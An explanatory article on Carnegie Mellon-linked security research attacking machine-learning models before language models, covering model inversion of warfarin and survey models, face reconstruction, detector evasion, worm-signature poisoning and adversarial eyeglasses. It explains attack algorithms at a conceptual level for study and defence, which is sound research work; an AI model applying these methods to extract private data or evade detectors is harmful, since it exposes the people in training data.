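# Carnegie Mellon Security Research on Attacking Machine Learning Before Language Models

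## Background: the researchers, the models and the idea of a threat model

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers give it thousands of labelled photographs, emails or medical records, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels reasonably well. Most research on these models measures how often they are right on ordinary inputs. Security researchers study how someone could make a model fail or extract private information from it. From 2015 onwards, a handful of them at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh developed two attacks that became well known. One infers private facts about the people whose records were used to train a model. The other uses printed eyeglass frames to make a face-recognition system miss the wearer or mistake the wearer for someone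 else.

### Who did the work

CyLab is Carnegie Mellon's institute for security and privacy research. It opened in 2003 with a $6.1 million grant from the Army Research Office, according to Lorenzo (2019), in *Celebrating 15 Years of CyLab*. The institute combined existing security work from three of the university's schools and the CERT Coordination Center, a federally funded group that helps organisations respond to attacks on the Internet. Carnegie Mellon University's *CyLab Aims to Ensure Safety, Privacy for All Computer Users* (2003) reports an initial team of more than 50 researchers and 80 students.

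The eyeglass study, *Accessorize to a Crime*, appeared in 2016. Three of its four authors were at Carnegie Mellon: Mahmood Sharif and Sruti Bhagavatula, then doctoral students, and Lujo Bauer, a professor of computer engineering and computer science. All three have been CyLab members. Bauer supervised Bhagavatula's doctorate and, according to the RSA Conference's profile *Mahmood Sharif*, co-supervised Sharif's with Nicolas Christin. The fourth author, Michael Reiter, worked at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. According to UNC's profile *Michael K. Reiter*, Reiter joined the Carnegie Mellon faculty in 2001, became CyLab's founding technical director there, and moved to North Carolina in 2007.

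Model inversion, a privacy attack that uses access to a model to infer hidden features of the inputs that trained it, first appeared in 2014 in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*. In that paper, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues applied it to a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Five of the six authors, including Matt Fredrikson, were at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the sixth, Simon Lin, was at the Marshfield Clinic Research Foundation. None was at Carnegie Mellon, though people often credit the whole idea to the university. The closest tie is that Somesh Jha, one of the Wisconsin authors, had earned a doctorate there in 1996, according to Jha's POPL 2016 conference profile.

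Carnegie Mellon became involved with the 2015 follow-up, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart. By then Fredrikson had moved to Carnegie Mellon and Thomas Ristenpart to Cornell Tech, while Jha remained at Wisconsin. The paper extended the Wisconsin idea with an attack that used the confidence scores commercial services return with their predictions.

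### What a model offers an attacker

Fredrikson and colleagues describe a model as a function that takes a list of features (the recorded facts about one case) and returns a response. In a photograph, each pixel is a feature. If the response is a number, such as a drug dose, the model is a regression. If the response comes from a fixed list, such as the names of a company's employees, the model is a classifier and the entries on the list are its classes.

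Many classifiers first compute a confidence score for each class, usually between 0 and 1, and then pick the class with the highest score. A recognizer for three employees might score a picture 0.90 for Ana, 0.07 for Ben and 0.03 for Chloe, and so output "Ana". Its operator may also set a threshold, and with a threshold of 0.95 the system would not accept the picture as any of the three. Scores can come from counting. A decision tree sorts each record through a series of questions, and if 100 training records reached the same end point and 89 of them had the label "yes", the tree outputs "yes" with confidence 0.89 for any new record that arrives there. Publishing these counts can matter because they describe real people in the training data.

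An attacker can also use scores to work out how to change an input. Take a toy model with two inputs, a and b, whose score is 0.2 + 0.5a − 0.3b. Raising a by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the score, and raising b by 0.1 subtracts 0.03. The gradient is the list of these rates, here (0.5, −0.3). It gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest, which in this case means raising a and lowering b in the ratio five to three. A neural network passes its input through many layers of simple units that each add up weighted numbers. Its gradient has one entry per pixel and differs from picture to picture, but a computer can calculate it quickly.

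Gradient descent uses this information in repeated small steps. To minimize (x − 3)² starting from x = 0, it computes the gradient, which is −6, and moves a tenth of that amount in the opposite direction, to 0.6. The gradient there is −4.8, so the next step leads to 1.08, and further steps bring x closer to 3. Training a neural network means using gradient descent to adjust its parameters and reduce its error on the examples. Many attacks use the same procedure but keep the parameters fixed and adjust the input.

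How easily an attacker can do so depends on access. With white-box access, the attacker can inspect the model's structure and parameters, and in the toy example reads 0.5 and −0.3 from the file. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, but can still learn a lot if the outputs include scores. Sending (0, 0) returns 0.2, sending (0.1, 0) returns 0.25, and dividing the difference by 0.1 recovers the 0.5. This crude method needs many queries, about 10,000 for a single step on a picture with 10,000 pixels. If the service returns only a name, most tiny changes to the picture don't change the output.

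Precision and recall also measure how well an attacker guesses. Suppose 1,000 people answered a survey and 100 of them admitted to an affair. An attacker names 50 people as having admitted it and is right about 40. Precision is the share of positive guesses that are correct, here 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. Recall is the share of true cases that the attacker found, here 40 out of 100, or 40 percent. Neither number means much alone, because an attacker who named all 1,000 people would have perfect recall but only 10 percent precision, and one who named a single person correctly would have perfect precision but only 1 percent recall. High precision is worrying for the people in the survey even when recall is low, because anyone the attacker names probably did admit to an affair.

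### Threat models

Security researchers look for attacks so that defenders can prepare. Ristenpart gave this reason for the warfarin study in the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*. Researchers usually start with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A system that is safe under one threat model can be impossible to defend under another.

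A login page protected by a four-digit code is a simple example. The attacker wants to enter Alice's account, knows her username and the length of the code, and can type guesses into the page until it locks after ten wrong ones. If Alice chose the code at random, ten guesses out of 10,000 possible codes give the attacker a one in a thousand chance of success. Suppose the attacker has also stolen the server's file of scrambled codes and knows the scrambling method. The attacker can then scramble all 10,000 possibilities on a private computer and find the match in well under a second. The code and the page are unchanged, but the lock does nothing against this attack.

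Sharif and colleagues point out that standard evaluations of face recognition assume "zero-effort attackers", people who make no attempt to fool the system. Their threat model gives the attacker one of two goals. Dodging means getting the system to output any name except the right one. Impersonation means getting it to output a specific other person's name, for instance to unlock that person's laptop. The attacker knows the algorithm and, in the main experiments, has white-box access to the trained network.

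The attacker's abilities are much narrower. The attacker cannot tamper with the training examples, because the system is already trained, and cannot edit the digital image. The attacker can only change their own appearance in front of the camera, with partial control over lighting, pose and distance. Sharif and colleagues call an attack that works under these limits physically realizable. They also require it to be inconspicuous, so that neither a bystander nor a guard watching the camera feed notices it. Heavy face paint may defeat the software but still lead someone to call the police. If the attack goes unnoticed, the attacker can also blame a failed match on chance, which could suit a thief or a shopper who dislikes being tracked.

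This threat model assumes an attacker who knows a lot about the system but is limited in what they can do. Someone trying to evade an airport camera will rarely have the parameters of the network behind it. A successful attack with white-box access therefore proves that the model has a weakness, but is less useful for judging how many people could exploit it. For this reason, Sharif and colleagues also ran experiments with black-box access to a commercial system.

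In the 2015 model inversion paper, Fredrikson and colleagues consider an attacker who is a paying customer of an online prediction service and wants to learn private facts about the people in its training data. The attacker knows whatever the service exposes, including background statistics such as how common each answer was, and can choose each query based on earlier responses. The attacker cannot see the training data or break into the server, and the company running the service is honest. The researchers left out break-ins and dishonest providers because security specialists already understood those dangers. They wanted to know how much private information leaks through a service that works as its designers intended.

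The customer's attack, model inversion, is an attack on confidentiality. The model's outputs may all be correct, and the harm lies in what an outsider can work out from them. Two other attacks of this type are membership inference, which determines whether a given person's record was in the training data, and attribute inference, which uses the model and the known fields of a record to fill in an unknown one. The glasses are an example of evasion, where the attacker alters an input so that the model's output is wrong. The same face recognizer can be vulnerable to both inversion and evasion. An attacker who reconstructs an enrolled person's face from the model could print the picture and hold it up to the camera, but Sharif and colleagues note that this is easy to see and that tests for a live person can catch it. Attackers can also corrupt the examples a model learns from, which researchers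 call poisoning.

### Attacks on learned detectors in the 2000s

Security teams were using systems that learn from examples well before neural networks became popular, and attackers adapted to them. An anomaly-based intrusion detector records what normal activity on a computer looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. One of the best known was stide, from the University of New Mexico, which watches the sequence of requests a program makes to the operating system and flags any short run of requests that never occurred in normal use.

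The length of that run strongly affects which attacks the detector can catch. Suppose normal records contain the sequences A-B-D and E-B-C. An attack that produces A-B-C is new, but a detector that checks two requests at a time finds only the familiar pairs A-B and B-C and raises no alarm. A detector that checks three at a time does raise one. Tan and Maxion's *Why 6?*, a 2002 study from Carnegie Mellon's Dependable Systems Laboratory, set out to define the limits within which stide works. The same year, *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, which they wrote with Killourhy, presented a method for finding such a detector's weak spots and altering well-known attacks to avoid detection. They had found no earlier study that gave attackers a systematic way of doing this. The technique was later called evasion. The paper appeared a year before CyLab was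 founded.

Spam changed in the same way. Early junk mail often made a plain sales pitch, but once filters that learned from examples were in wide use, senders began disguising their messages as legitimate mail. In *Paragraph* (2006), James Newsome and Dawn Song of Carnegie Mellon and Brad Karp of University College London considered a worse possibility. They observed that a spam filter or a worm detector learns what is malicious from samples that the attacker wrote. Textbook theory assumes that examples come from nature or from a helpful teacher, but these come from a hostile one.

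Their main target was Polygraph, an earlier system by Newsome and others that generates signatures for Internet worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. A worm can scramble most of its content, but to exploit a given software flaw it must include certain fixed strings of bytes. The simplest version of Polygraph collects worm samples, keeps every string that appears in all of them, and blocks traffic that contains the full set.

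Newsome and colleagues defeated Polygraph with red herrings. The worm's author invents α meaningless strings and puts each one into any given copy of the worm with probability p. After the detector has seen s samples, about α·pˢ of these strings will have appeared in every sample by chance, and the detector adds them to the signature. A later copy that lacks even one of them escapes detection. The expected share of copies that escape is 1 − p^(α·pˢ). With 400 strings and p = 0.995, this is roughly 70 percent after 100 samples and about 15 percent after 500. In the researchers' analysis, a worm that Polygraph could otherwise have stopped at 0.5 percent of vulnerable machines would reach 33 percent. Every sample in this attack has the correct label, so more careful labelling does not help.

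Their paper also sorts attackers by ability. Some can manipulate the malicious samples, some can plant misleading material in the pool of suspicious examples, and some can plant it in the pool of innocent ones. This is a threat model for machine learning, though it isn't called one, and it was written at Carnegie Mellon nine years before the model inversion paper. The two sets of papers have no authors in common, so the similarity is better evidence of a shared habit in the security field than of one research group passing on its methods.

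### Adversarial examples in neural networks

An attacker builds spam and worms from scratch, but around 2013 researchers found that image classifiers could fail on inputs that looked ordinary. Battista Biggio and colleagues published a method in 2013 that used gradients to alter inputs so that they evaded a classifier, and tested it on handwritten digits and a detector of malicious PDF files. A few months later, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that highly accurate neural networks would misclassify a photograph after a change too slight for a person to see. Such deliberately altered inputs became known as adversarial examples.

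Sharif and colleagues build on Szegedy's method and restate it in their paper. Let x be the image, f(x) the network's list of confidence scores, and r the change to the pixels. The attacker picks a wrong class and writes down the ideal output h, which has a 1 for that class and 0 for all the others. The task is then to find the r that minimises

|f(x + r) − h| + κ|r|

while keeping every pixel within its legal range. The first term shrinks as the output approaches the one the attacker wants. The second shrinks as the change gets smaller, and the constant κ sets the balance between them. The bars stand for a norm, a measure of size. Szegedy's choice was usually the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which belongs to a family called Lp norms; another member of the family records only the largest change to any pixel. Because a network must have usable gradients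 in order to train at all, gradient descent can solve the problem for anyone with white-box access.

Researchers disagreed about the cause. Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that adversarial examples are rare points that even a large training set will miss, and reported that adding some of them to the training data, correctly labelled, made the network slightly harder to fool. Later researchers attributed the weakness to the simple arithmetic inside the network. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, so with weights of size 1, shifting 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each in the harmful direction can move the sum by 100. If this explanation is right, the weakness is a result of the network's design, and a bigger training set would not remove it.

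The formula implies a threat model in which the attacker knows f completely and can set each pixel of the image to an exact value, and a small |r| is taken to mean that nobody will notice the change. A person standing in front of a camera cannot control pixels this way. The best r usually covers the entire picture, including the wall behind the person's head, and it may depend on differences in shade too fine for a printer to produce or a camera to pick up.

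## Inferring private answers from models published by a commercial service

Warfarin prevents strokes by slowing blood clotting, but it is hard to prescribe because the right dose can differ tenfold between patients and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, together with age and height, account for 54 percent of the variation in dose. Medical researchers therefore train models that predict a patient's dose from genes, age, weight and medical history. They usually keep the patient records confidential but publish the model. In the 2014 study that introduced model inversion, Fredrikson and colleagues tested whether an outsider could use such a model to infer a patient's genes from the dose.

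Their model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. The data came from the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium, which collected records at 21 sites in nine countries. Fredrikson and colleagues trained the model on 2,644 patients and held back 853 others for testing. The consortium had already released these records without names, so the team could check every guess. The team used the data as a stand-in for similar records that hospitals do not release.

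The attacker in this study can query the model and knows the patient's stable dose, which is the dose that brought the patient's clotting into the desired range. The attacker also knows how common each feature value is and how large the model's typical error is, because researchers often publish both. In one version of the attack, the attacker otherwise knows only the patient's age, race, height and weight. In another, the attacker knows everything in the patient's record except the two genes.

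### Working back from the dose to the gene

Everyone has two copies of VKORC1, and each copy is of type G or type A, so a patient is G/G, A/G or A/A. The inversion algorithm has four lines:

1. Go through the possible values of the unknown feature one at a time.
2. Put the candidate value into the patient's record next to the known features.
3. Run the model on the completed record. Give the candidate a weight equal to its prior probability (how common it is among patients) multiplied by a number for how well the model's output fits the patient's real dose.
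4. Return the candidate with the largest weight.

Suppose a patient takes 42 mg a week. Given this patient's age, weight and history, the model predicts 52 mg for G/G, 40 mg for A/G and 30 mg for A/A. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg, the fit scores are 0.61, 0.98 and 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match. Multiplying each score by its prior probability (0.30, 0.34 and 0.36) gives weights of about 0.18, 0.33 and 0.18, so the algorithm returns A/G, with a probability of roughly 48 percent. The gaps between these invented doses are realistic. The consortium's formula, which Fredrikson and colleagues showed in their conference talk, subtracts 1.6974 from the square root of the dose for an A/A patient compared with G/G, which lowers 52 mg to about 30.

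If the attacker is missing other features too, the algorithm tries every possible combination of their values and adds up the weights for each genotype. This works only when the unknown features have few possible values. A photograph has too many possible combinations of pixel values to try, so the researchers needed another method for reconstructing faces.

The algorithm multiplies the prior probabilities together as if the features were unrelated. Fredrikson and colleagues show that, for an attacker who knows only how common each value is, this assumption is the least biased and gives the fewest expected errors. It can still describe real patients poorly. If A/A is much more common in one ethnic group than in another, the algorithm ignores this difference even when it is given the patient's race.

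Always guessing the most common VKORC1 combination would be right for 36 percent of patients. The attack was right for up to 58 percent, about five points below a model that the researchers trained directly on the records to predict the gene. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the directly trained model did better than always guessing the most common variant, which is right about 75 percent of the time. The attack can recover only what the dose reveals, and in a linear model the dose reveals little about CYP2C9.

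The prior probabilities also affect which patients the attack identifies. *Machine Learning for Risk Prediction and Privacy in Electronic Health Records* (Lantz 2016), a dissertation by one of the study's co-authors, describes a version that gave every candidate the same prior weight. It guessed CYP2C9 less accurately than always choosing the most common variant would, but it was better at spotting patients with rare variants. Adding the priors raised accuracy to the level of always choosing the most common variant, but removed most of the ability to spot rare ones. The same problem appeared a year later with survey answers.

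Most of the gain on VKORC1 comes from the medical fact that the gene affects the dose, which also holds for patients the model never saw. Fredrikson and colleagues found that VKORC1 guesses were about three points more accurate for the 2,644 training patients than for the 853 others. On average, a gap remained when they divided the patients in 100 other ways. The model therefore leaked a little information specific to its training patients. By comparison, Lantz found that an attacker who had the nameless records themselves could infer those patients' genes with close to 100 percent accuracy.

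### What privacy cost the simulated patients

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change a published result. A randomised procedure has this property if, for any two databases that differ in one person's row, each possible set of outputs is at most e^ε times as likely with one database as with the other, where ε is the privacy budget. The factor is 2.7 with ε = 1, 148 with ε = 5, and nearly 500 million with ε = 20, which is hardly a limit. Procedures reach a small ε by adding random noise, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

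Fredrikson and colleagues tried two published methods of adding noise. One adds it to the expression that the regression minimises during training. The other adds it to a table of counts, generates artificial patient records from the table and trains an ordinary model on those records. With the noisy regression at ε = 1, the attack on VKORC1 beat the 36 percent baseline by only five percentage points, and it did no better on training patients than on others. At ε = 5, the attack again did better on training patients than on others. By ε = 20, it worked almost as well as it did without noise.

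The researchers then simulated a clinical trial to find out how the noise would affect patients. They started each simulated patient, drawn from the 853 held-back records, on each of three doses: the standard 10 mg a day, the ordinary model's dose, and a private model's dose. A physiological model used the patient's genes and background to calculate how quickly the blood would clot over the next 90 days. At simulated clinic visits, the program adjusted the dose by the rules of CoumaGen, a real warfarin trial. It then converted the clotting measurements into risks of stroke, bleeding and death, using rates from an earlier analysis of warfarin patients.

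At ε = 5 and below, patients who started on a private model's dose generally faced higher risks of stroke, bleeding and death than patients on the standard dose, with increases of up to 26 percent. A private model with worse results than the standard dose has no use, because the standard dose is the same for everyone and reveals nothing about any patient. At ε = 20 and above, the private models reduced deaths and strokes compared with the standard dose but gave almost no protection against the attack. The team found no value of ε that stopped the attack without adding to patients' risk.

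This result depends on a simulation and on two particular ways of adding noise. Later in 2015, *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) used the same records and simulation with a simpler way of adding noise. The regression was trained with a penalty on large coefficients, and noise was then added to the finished coefficients. The penalty limits how far any one patient can shift the coefficients, so less noise is enough. The resulting models were accurate at ε = 0.1 and put the simulated patients at much lower risk than the earlier noisy regression, which had needed ε = 5 or more to be accurate.

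The better models were also easier to invert. At ε = 0.2, the attack guessed VKORC1 correctly for 45 percent of patients, compared with 35 percent under the earlier method, which is no better than always guessing the most common type. Wu and colleagues proved that this pattern is general, because a model with less noise is more accurate both for predicting doses and for guessing genotypes. Still, 45 percent is below the 58 percent that the attack had reached against a model with no noise, so the conflict between safe dosing and genetic privacy was less severe than it had looked in 2014. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) also reports that moderate noise on the coefficients limits VKORC1 guesses while keeping dose predictions satisfactory. That conclusion is based on the size of the prediction errors, not on a simulated trial.

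### Decision trees in BigML's gallery

The algorithm is not specific to medicine. In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues tried it on BigML, a company whose customers upload data, train decision trees and can publish them in a gallery for others to use, free or for a fee per query. Two trees in the gallery were trained on answers to surveys that had asked embarrassing questions.

As in the 2015 threat model, the attacker is an ordinary customer, here a BigML user who wants to know how a particular person answered the embarrassing question. The attacker knows all or most of the person's other answers, including the one the tree predicts. For every tree, BigML publishes how common each answer was and a table of how often the tree predicts one outcome when another is correct. If the owner has published the tree as a white box, the attacker can also download it and see how many training records ended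 up on each branch.

The black-box attack is the warfarin algorithm with the confusion table in place of the bell curve. It is cheap, needing two to four queries per person. The white-box attack uses the counts. For each possible answer v to the sensitive question, it calculates

score(v) = P(v) × (records on branches that fit both v and the known answers) ÷ (records on all branches that fit v)

and returns the answer with the highest score. P(v) is the share of all respondents who gave answer v. The fraction estimates how likely someone who answered v is to give the known answers as well. The formula as printed in 2015 has the same range for both sums, and if that were meant literally they would cancel and leave only P(v). The version above is the natural reading in which the counts make a difference.

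A small invented decision tree shows how the counts can change a guess. It was trained on data from 100 people and predicts how a person likes their steak from the answers to two questions.

| Branch | Smokes? | Has cheated on a partner? | Training records | Tree's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 12 | Rare |
| 2 | Yes | No | 4 | Well done |
| 3 | No | Yes | 5 | Rare |
| 4 | No | No | 79 | Well done |

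Say Dana smokes and likes steak rare, and the attacker wants to know whether Dana has cheated. Of all survey respondents, 17 percent said they had. Suppose the confusion table shows that, for people who like steak rare, the tree outputs "rare" 80 percent of the time and "well done" 20 percent of the time. In the black-box attack, the attacker tries "yes", gets the output "rare", and calculates 0.17 × 0.8 = 0.136. The attacker then tries "no", gets "well done", and calculates 0.83 × 0.2 = 0.166. The second number is larger, so the attacker guesses that Dana has not cheated.

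The white-box attack ignores the steak preference and compares the two branches for smokers. For "yes", the score is 0.17 × 12/17 = 0.12. For "no", it is 0.83 × 4/83 = 0.04. The attack guesses that Dana has cheated, at odds of three to one, because 12 of the 16 smokers in the data had cheated, a fact the tree's owner published unintentionally.

Every branch of this toy tree includes an answer to the sensitive question, so the counts alone determine the attack's guess. In a larger tree, many branches don't include that question and so fit both answers equally well. For people on those branches, the attack leans towards the more common answer, which was "no" in both real surveys.

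### Two surveys and a few dozen people

The news site FiveThirtyEight commissioned the first survey in 2014 for an article on whether people who take risks also like their steak rare. Of its 553 respondents, 332 answered both the steak question and the question "Have you ever cheated on your significant other?" The second dataset was a subset of the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. An economist had compiled the subset to study the effects of pornography. It covered 51,020 people, of whom 16,127 had said both how happy their marriage was and whether they had watched X-rated movies in the last year. Both datasets were public, so the researchers could check the attacker's guesses.

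They compared the two attacks with a coin flip, with always guessing "no", and with an "ideal" attacker who predicts the sensitive answer with a decision tree trained on the real data. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Steak: precision | Steak: recall | Steak: accuracy | Social Survey: precision | Social Survey: recall | Social Survey: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100.0 | 98.6 | 99.8 | 61.5 | 2.3 | 80.3 |
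| White-box attack | 100.0 | 21.1 | 86.4 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 80.3 |
| Black-box attack | 85.7 | 21.1 | 85.8 | 38.8 | 1.0 | 80.0 |
| Always "no" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.0 |
| Coin flip | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The white-box attack made no false accusations on either survey, a result that Fredrikson and colleagues put first, but it found few people. In the steak survey, it found 12 of the about 57 people who had admitted to cheating, a recall of 21.1 percent. In the General Social Survey, it found about 20 of the roughly 3,000 people who had answered "yes".

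The two attacks differ even less on the steak survey. The percentages fit a black-box attack that accused 14 people and was right about 12 of them. The white-box attack, which used the branch counts, was right about the same number and made no mistakes, but a method that is wrong one time in five would still get 12 out of 12 about 7 percent of the time. The counts mattered more on the General Social Survey, where the black-box attack was wrong in about 60 percent of its accusations and the white-box attack was wrong in none.

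Accuracy is a poor way to judge either attack. On the steak survey, always guessing "no" is right 82.9 percent of the time without identifying anyone, and the white-box attack is only 3.5 points more accurate. The table is also misleading in listing the precision of a coin flip as 50 percent. When "yes" guesses are made at random, their precision equals the share of people whose answer is "yes", which is about 17 percent on the steak survey and just under 20 percent on the General Social Survey. Even the weak black-box result of 38.8 percent on the General Social Survey is therefore about twice as good as chance.

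The General Social Survey column also contains an error. If an attacker guesses "no" for everyone and then changes some guesses to "yes", only false accusations can lower the accuracy. With no false accusations, the white-box attack must be at least as accurate as guessing "no" for everyone. But the table lists 80.3 percent for the attack and 82.0 percent for guessing "no".

Two swapped digits would explain the discrepancy. If the rule's true accuracy was 80.2 percent, another 20 or so correct answers among 16,127 would bring the attack to 80.3, exactly as printed. When Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022), always guessing "no" was right for 80.2 percent of their 15,235 training records from the same survey. They had selected the rows somewhat differently, so their result strongly supports this explanation but does not prove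 it. The 2015 discussion also describes the attacks as slightly less accurate than the baseline on this survey, which with the corrected figure would be true only of the black-box attack.

Low recall was partly a result of the method. Both 2015 attacks multiply by the prior probability, and with about 80 percent of people answering "no", only strong evidence can produce a "yes". Mehnaz and colleagues dropped the prior. Their attacker also knows the true value of what the tree predicts for the person, and queries the tree twice, with the sensitive answer set to "yes" and then to "no". If only one setting produces the correct prediction, the attacker picks that one. If both do, the attacker picks the one with the higher confidence score, and if neither does, the one with the lower. The idea is that a tree trained on the person's real record should do best when the query matches that record.

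Against a BigML tree trained on the General Social Survey, this attack found far more of the people who had answered "yes" than the 2015 black-box attack did, and with better precision. A second version by Mehnaz and colleagues uses only the predicted labels and did about as well, so hiding the confidence scores would not have prevented the attack. But against a neural network trained on the same survey, the 2015 attack labeled six people as "yes" and was right about one, and the new attacks did little better than random guessing. How much an attacker can learn therefore depends heavily on the type of model as well as the data.

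### People inside and outside the training data

Fredrikson and colleagues tested whether the attack worked better on people in the training data than on people outside it. For each survey, they trained 100 trees, each on a random half of the rows, and attacked both halves. An attack that works better on the training half exploits those people's own records. If it works equally well on both halves, it relies on patterns that hold for people in general, and whether that is a privacy breach depends on the definition.

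The attacks did much better on people whose answers had gone into the tree. In their summary, the researchers report that white-box precision on the steak survey improved by a factor of 593 and recall by a factor of 371 for people in the training half. In their discussion, they report gains across both surveys of as much as 70 percent in precision and 20 percent in recall.

Precision cannot exceed 100 percent, so a 593-fold improvement would mean that precision for people outside the training half was below 0.2 percent, even though random accusations would be right 17 percent of the time. That could happen only if the attack made hardly any correct accusations about those people. A simpler explanation is that the multiplication signs should be percent signs. A 593 percent increase would fit a rise in precision from about 12 to 82 percent, and a 371 percent increase would fit a rise in recall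 from about 5 to 25 percent. Those rises match the 70 and 20 percentage points given in the discussion.

On either reading, the gap is far larger than the three points in the warfarin study. The two models store their training data very differently. The warfarin regression reduces 2,644 patients to a few coefficients, each averaged over all of them. A decision tree can keep dividing people until a branch holds only a few, and the count on that branch is close to a record of those individuals.

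### Where the tree asks the sensitive question

Fredrikson and colleagues looked for a defence that would leave the tree useful. They changed the training procedure so that it could use the sensitive question only at one chosen level, after a set number of other questions. For each of 12 levels, they trained trees on 100 random samples of the steak survey, each containing 90 percent of the rows, and measured how well the white-box attack worked and how well the trees predicted answers about steak.

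The attack was weakest when the sensitive question came near the top or the bottom of the tree. Trees used the question most often when it was allowed at level eight, and about one-sixth as often at level 12. By that depth the procedure had usually stopped dividing people, so many branches never included the question and gave the attacker no information to use. When the question is at the top, the tree uses it once, before the other questions. With the question there, the attack was only one percent more accurate than always guessing "no". This position also gave the best predictions about steak, so the defence did not reduce the model's accuracy on this survey.

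The evidence for the defence is thin. It comes from one survey of 332 people, and the decision tree being protected predicted steak preferences correctly less than 40 percent of the time. The researchers measured the attack by its accuracy. Without the defence, the attack was only 3.5 points more accurate than always guessing "no", yet all 12 of its accusations were correct. An attack held to one percent above that baseline could therefore still expose a few people with high confidence. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it, which they left to future work.

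## Reconstructing faces from a recognition model

The attacks on warfarin doses and survey answers try every possible value, which is impossible in practice for a photograph. In the other half of their 2015 paper, Fredrikson and colleagues worked with pictures of 10,304 pixels, each a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2 to the power of 10,304 pictures to try. The attacker also knows less than in the survey attacks, with only a name on the recognizer's list, and wants to see that person's face.

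### From a blank image to a face

The method, called MI-Face, replaces the exhaustive search with gradient descent. Let f(x) be the confidence score that the model gives to the target's name when it receives picture x. The attack looks for the picture with the lowest cost, defined as

c(x) = 1 − f(x) + AuxTerm(x)

AuxTerm leaves room for anything the attacker already knows about the picture, such as a blurred version of it. An attacker with only a name sets it to zero, and the cost is then the gap between the score and a perfect 1. The algorithm runs as follows:

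1. Start with a blank picture in which every pixel is 0.
2. Compute the gradient of the cost and move each pixel a short way in the opposite direction, by 0.1 times the gradient.
3. Clean the picture with image filters, if the attack uses any.
4. Stop if the cost has failed to improve over the last 100 steps, if the score is high enough, or after 5,000 steps. Otherwise go back to step 2.
5. Return the picture with the lowest cost.

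The printed rule for a "high enough" score contains an error. It ends the search once the cost is 0.99 or less, which requires a confidence of only 1 percent. With 40 possible names, the average score is already 2.5 percent, so many searches would end after a single step. The researchers presumably meant a confidence of 99 percent.

The researchers trained three models on a face database from AT&T Laboratories Cambridge, which holds 400 black-and-white photographs, ten each of 40 people, with different lighting and expressions and sometimes with glasses. They used seven photographs of each person for training and three for testing. The simplest model, softmax regression, computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each person and converts the 40 sums into scores. The multilayer perceptron adds a hidden layer of 3,000 units between the pixels and the output. The stacked denoising autoencoder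 has two hidden layers, of 1,000 and 300 units, and each layer learns to compress its input so that it can rebuild it.

| Model | Hidden layers | Recognition errors | Average time per attack | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 0 | 7.5% | 1.4 seconds | 5.6 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1 | 4.2% | 21.6 minutes | 3,096 |
| Stacked denoising autoencoder | 2 | 3.3% | 11.5 minutes | 4,729 |

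The error rates fit nine, five and four mistakes on the 120 test photographs, so the best and worst recognizers were only five pictures apart. The attack results differed much more. The attack recovered faces with sharp features from softmax regression, a faint outline of a face from the perceptron, and a blur from the autoencoder, even though that was the only model for which the team cleaned the images. For the autoencoder, the search adjusts the 1,000 numbers in the first hidden layer instead of the pixels. After each step, the program turns these numbers back into a picture, removes noise, sharpens it and compresses it again.

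Softmax regression was so easy to invert because the gradient of a name's score comes directly from the model's weights. If the weights start at zero, training makes each name's weights a sum of the training photographs, with the person's own pictures added and everyone else's subtracted. A few gradient steps are therefore enough to produce something close to an overlay of the person's photographs. The search also cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, because the function it minimizes has none.

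Hidden layers remove both advantages. Many pixel patterns that look nothing like the person can also score highly, and gradient descent goes to whichever is nearby. The searches on the autoencoder averaged 4,729 of the 5,000 steps allowed, so many probably reached the limit.

### A line-up on Mechanical Turk

To test whether people could recognize the faces, the researchers hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In each trial, a worker saw one reconstruction and five photographs from the AT&T database, and either picked the matching person or answered "not present". The target was among the five in 80 percent of the trials. In another 10 percent, the worker saw a real photograph instead of the reconstruction, which measured how well workers could match faces at all. The team ran every batch three times with the same pictures to see whether workers agreed.

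Each task paid 8 cents, plus 5 cents for a correct answer, and usually took less than 40 seconds. To keep out careless workers, the researchers hired only people who had completed at least 1,000 jobs with an approval rating of 95 percent or more. Each worker could do at most three tasks in one experiment.

With faces from softmax regression, workers answered correctly in 75 percent of trials. When the target was among the photographs, they picked the right person up to 87 percent of the time. A random choice among the six answers would be right 17 percent of the time. Workers did worse with the other two models, but still at least twice as well as chance. For softmax regression, the paper's introduction gives an average above 80 percent for all workers and close to 95 percent for "skilled" ones.

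These numbers measure different things. The 75 percent includes trials where the right answer was "not present", and the lower figure suggests that workers often picked somebody anyway. The researchers also counted a reconstruction as successful if at least two of its three workers were right. This majority vote raises the rate even though the pictures are the same. If each worker is right 80 percent of the time and they answer independently, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time.

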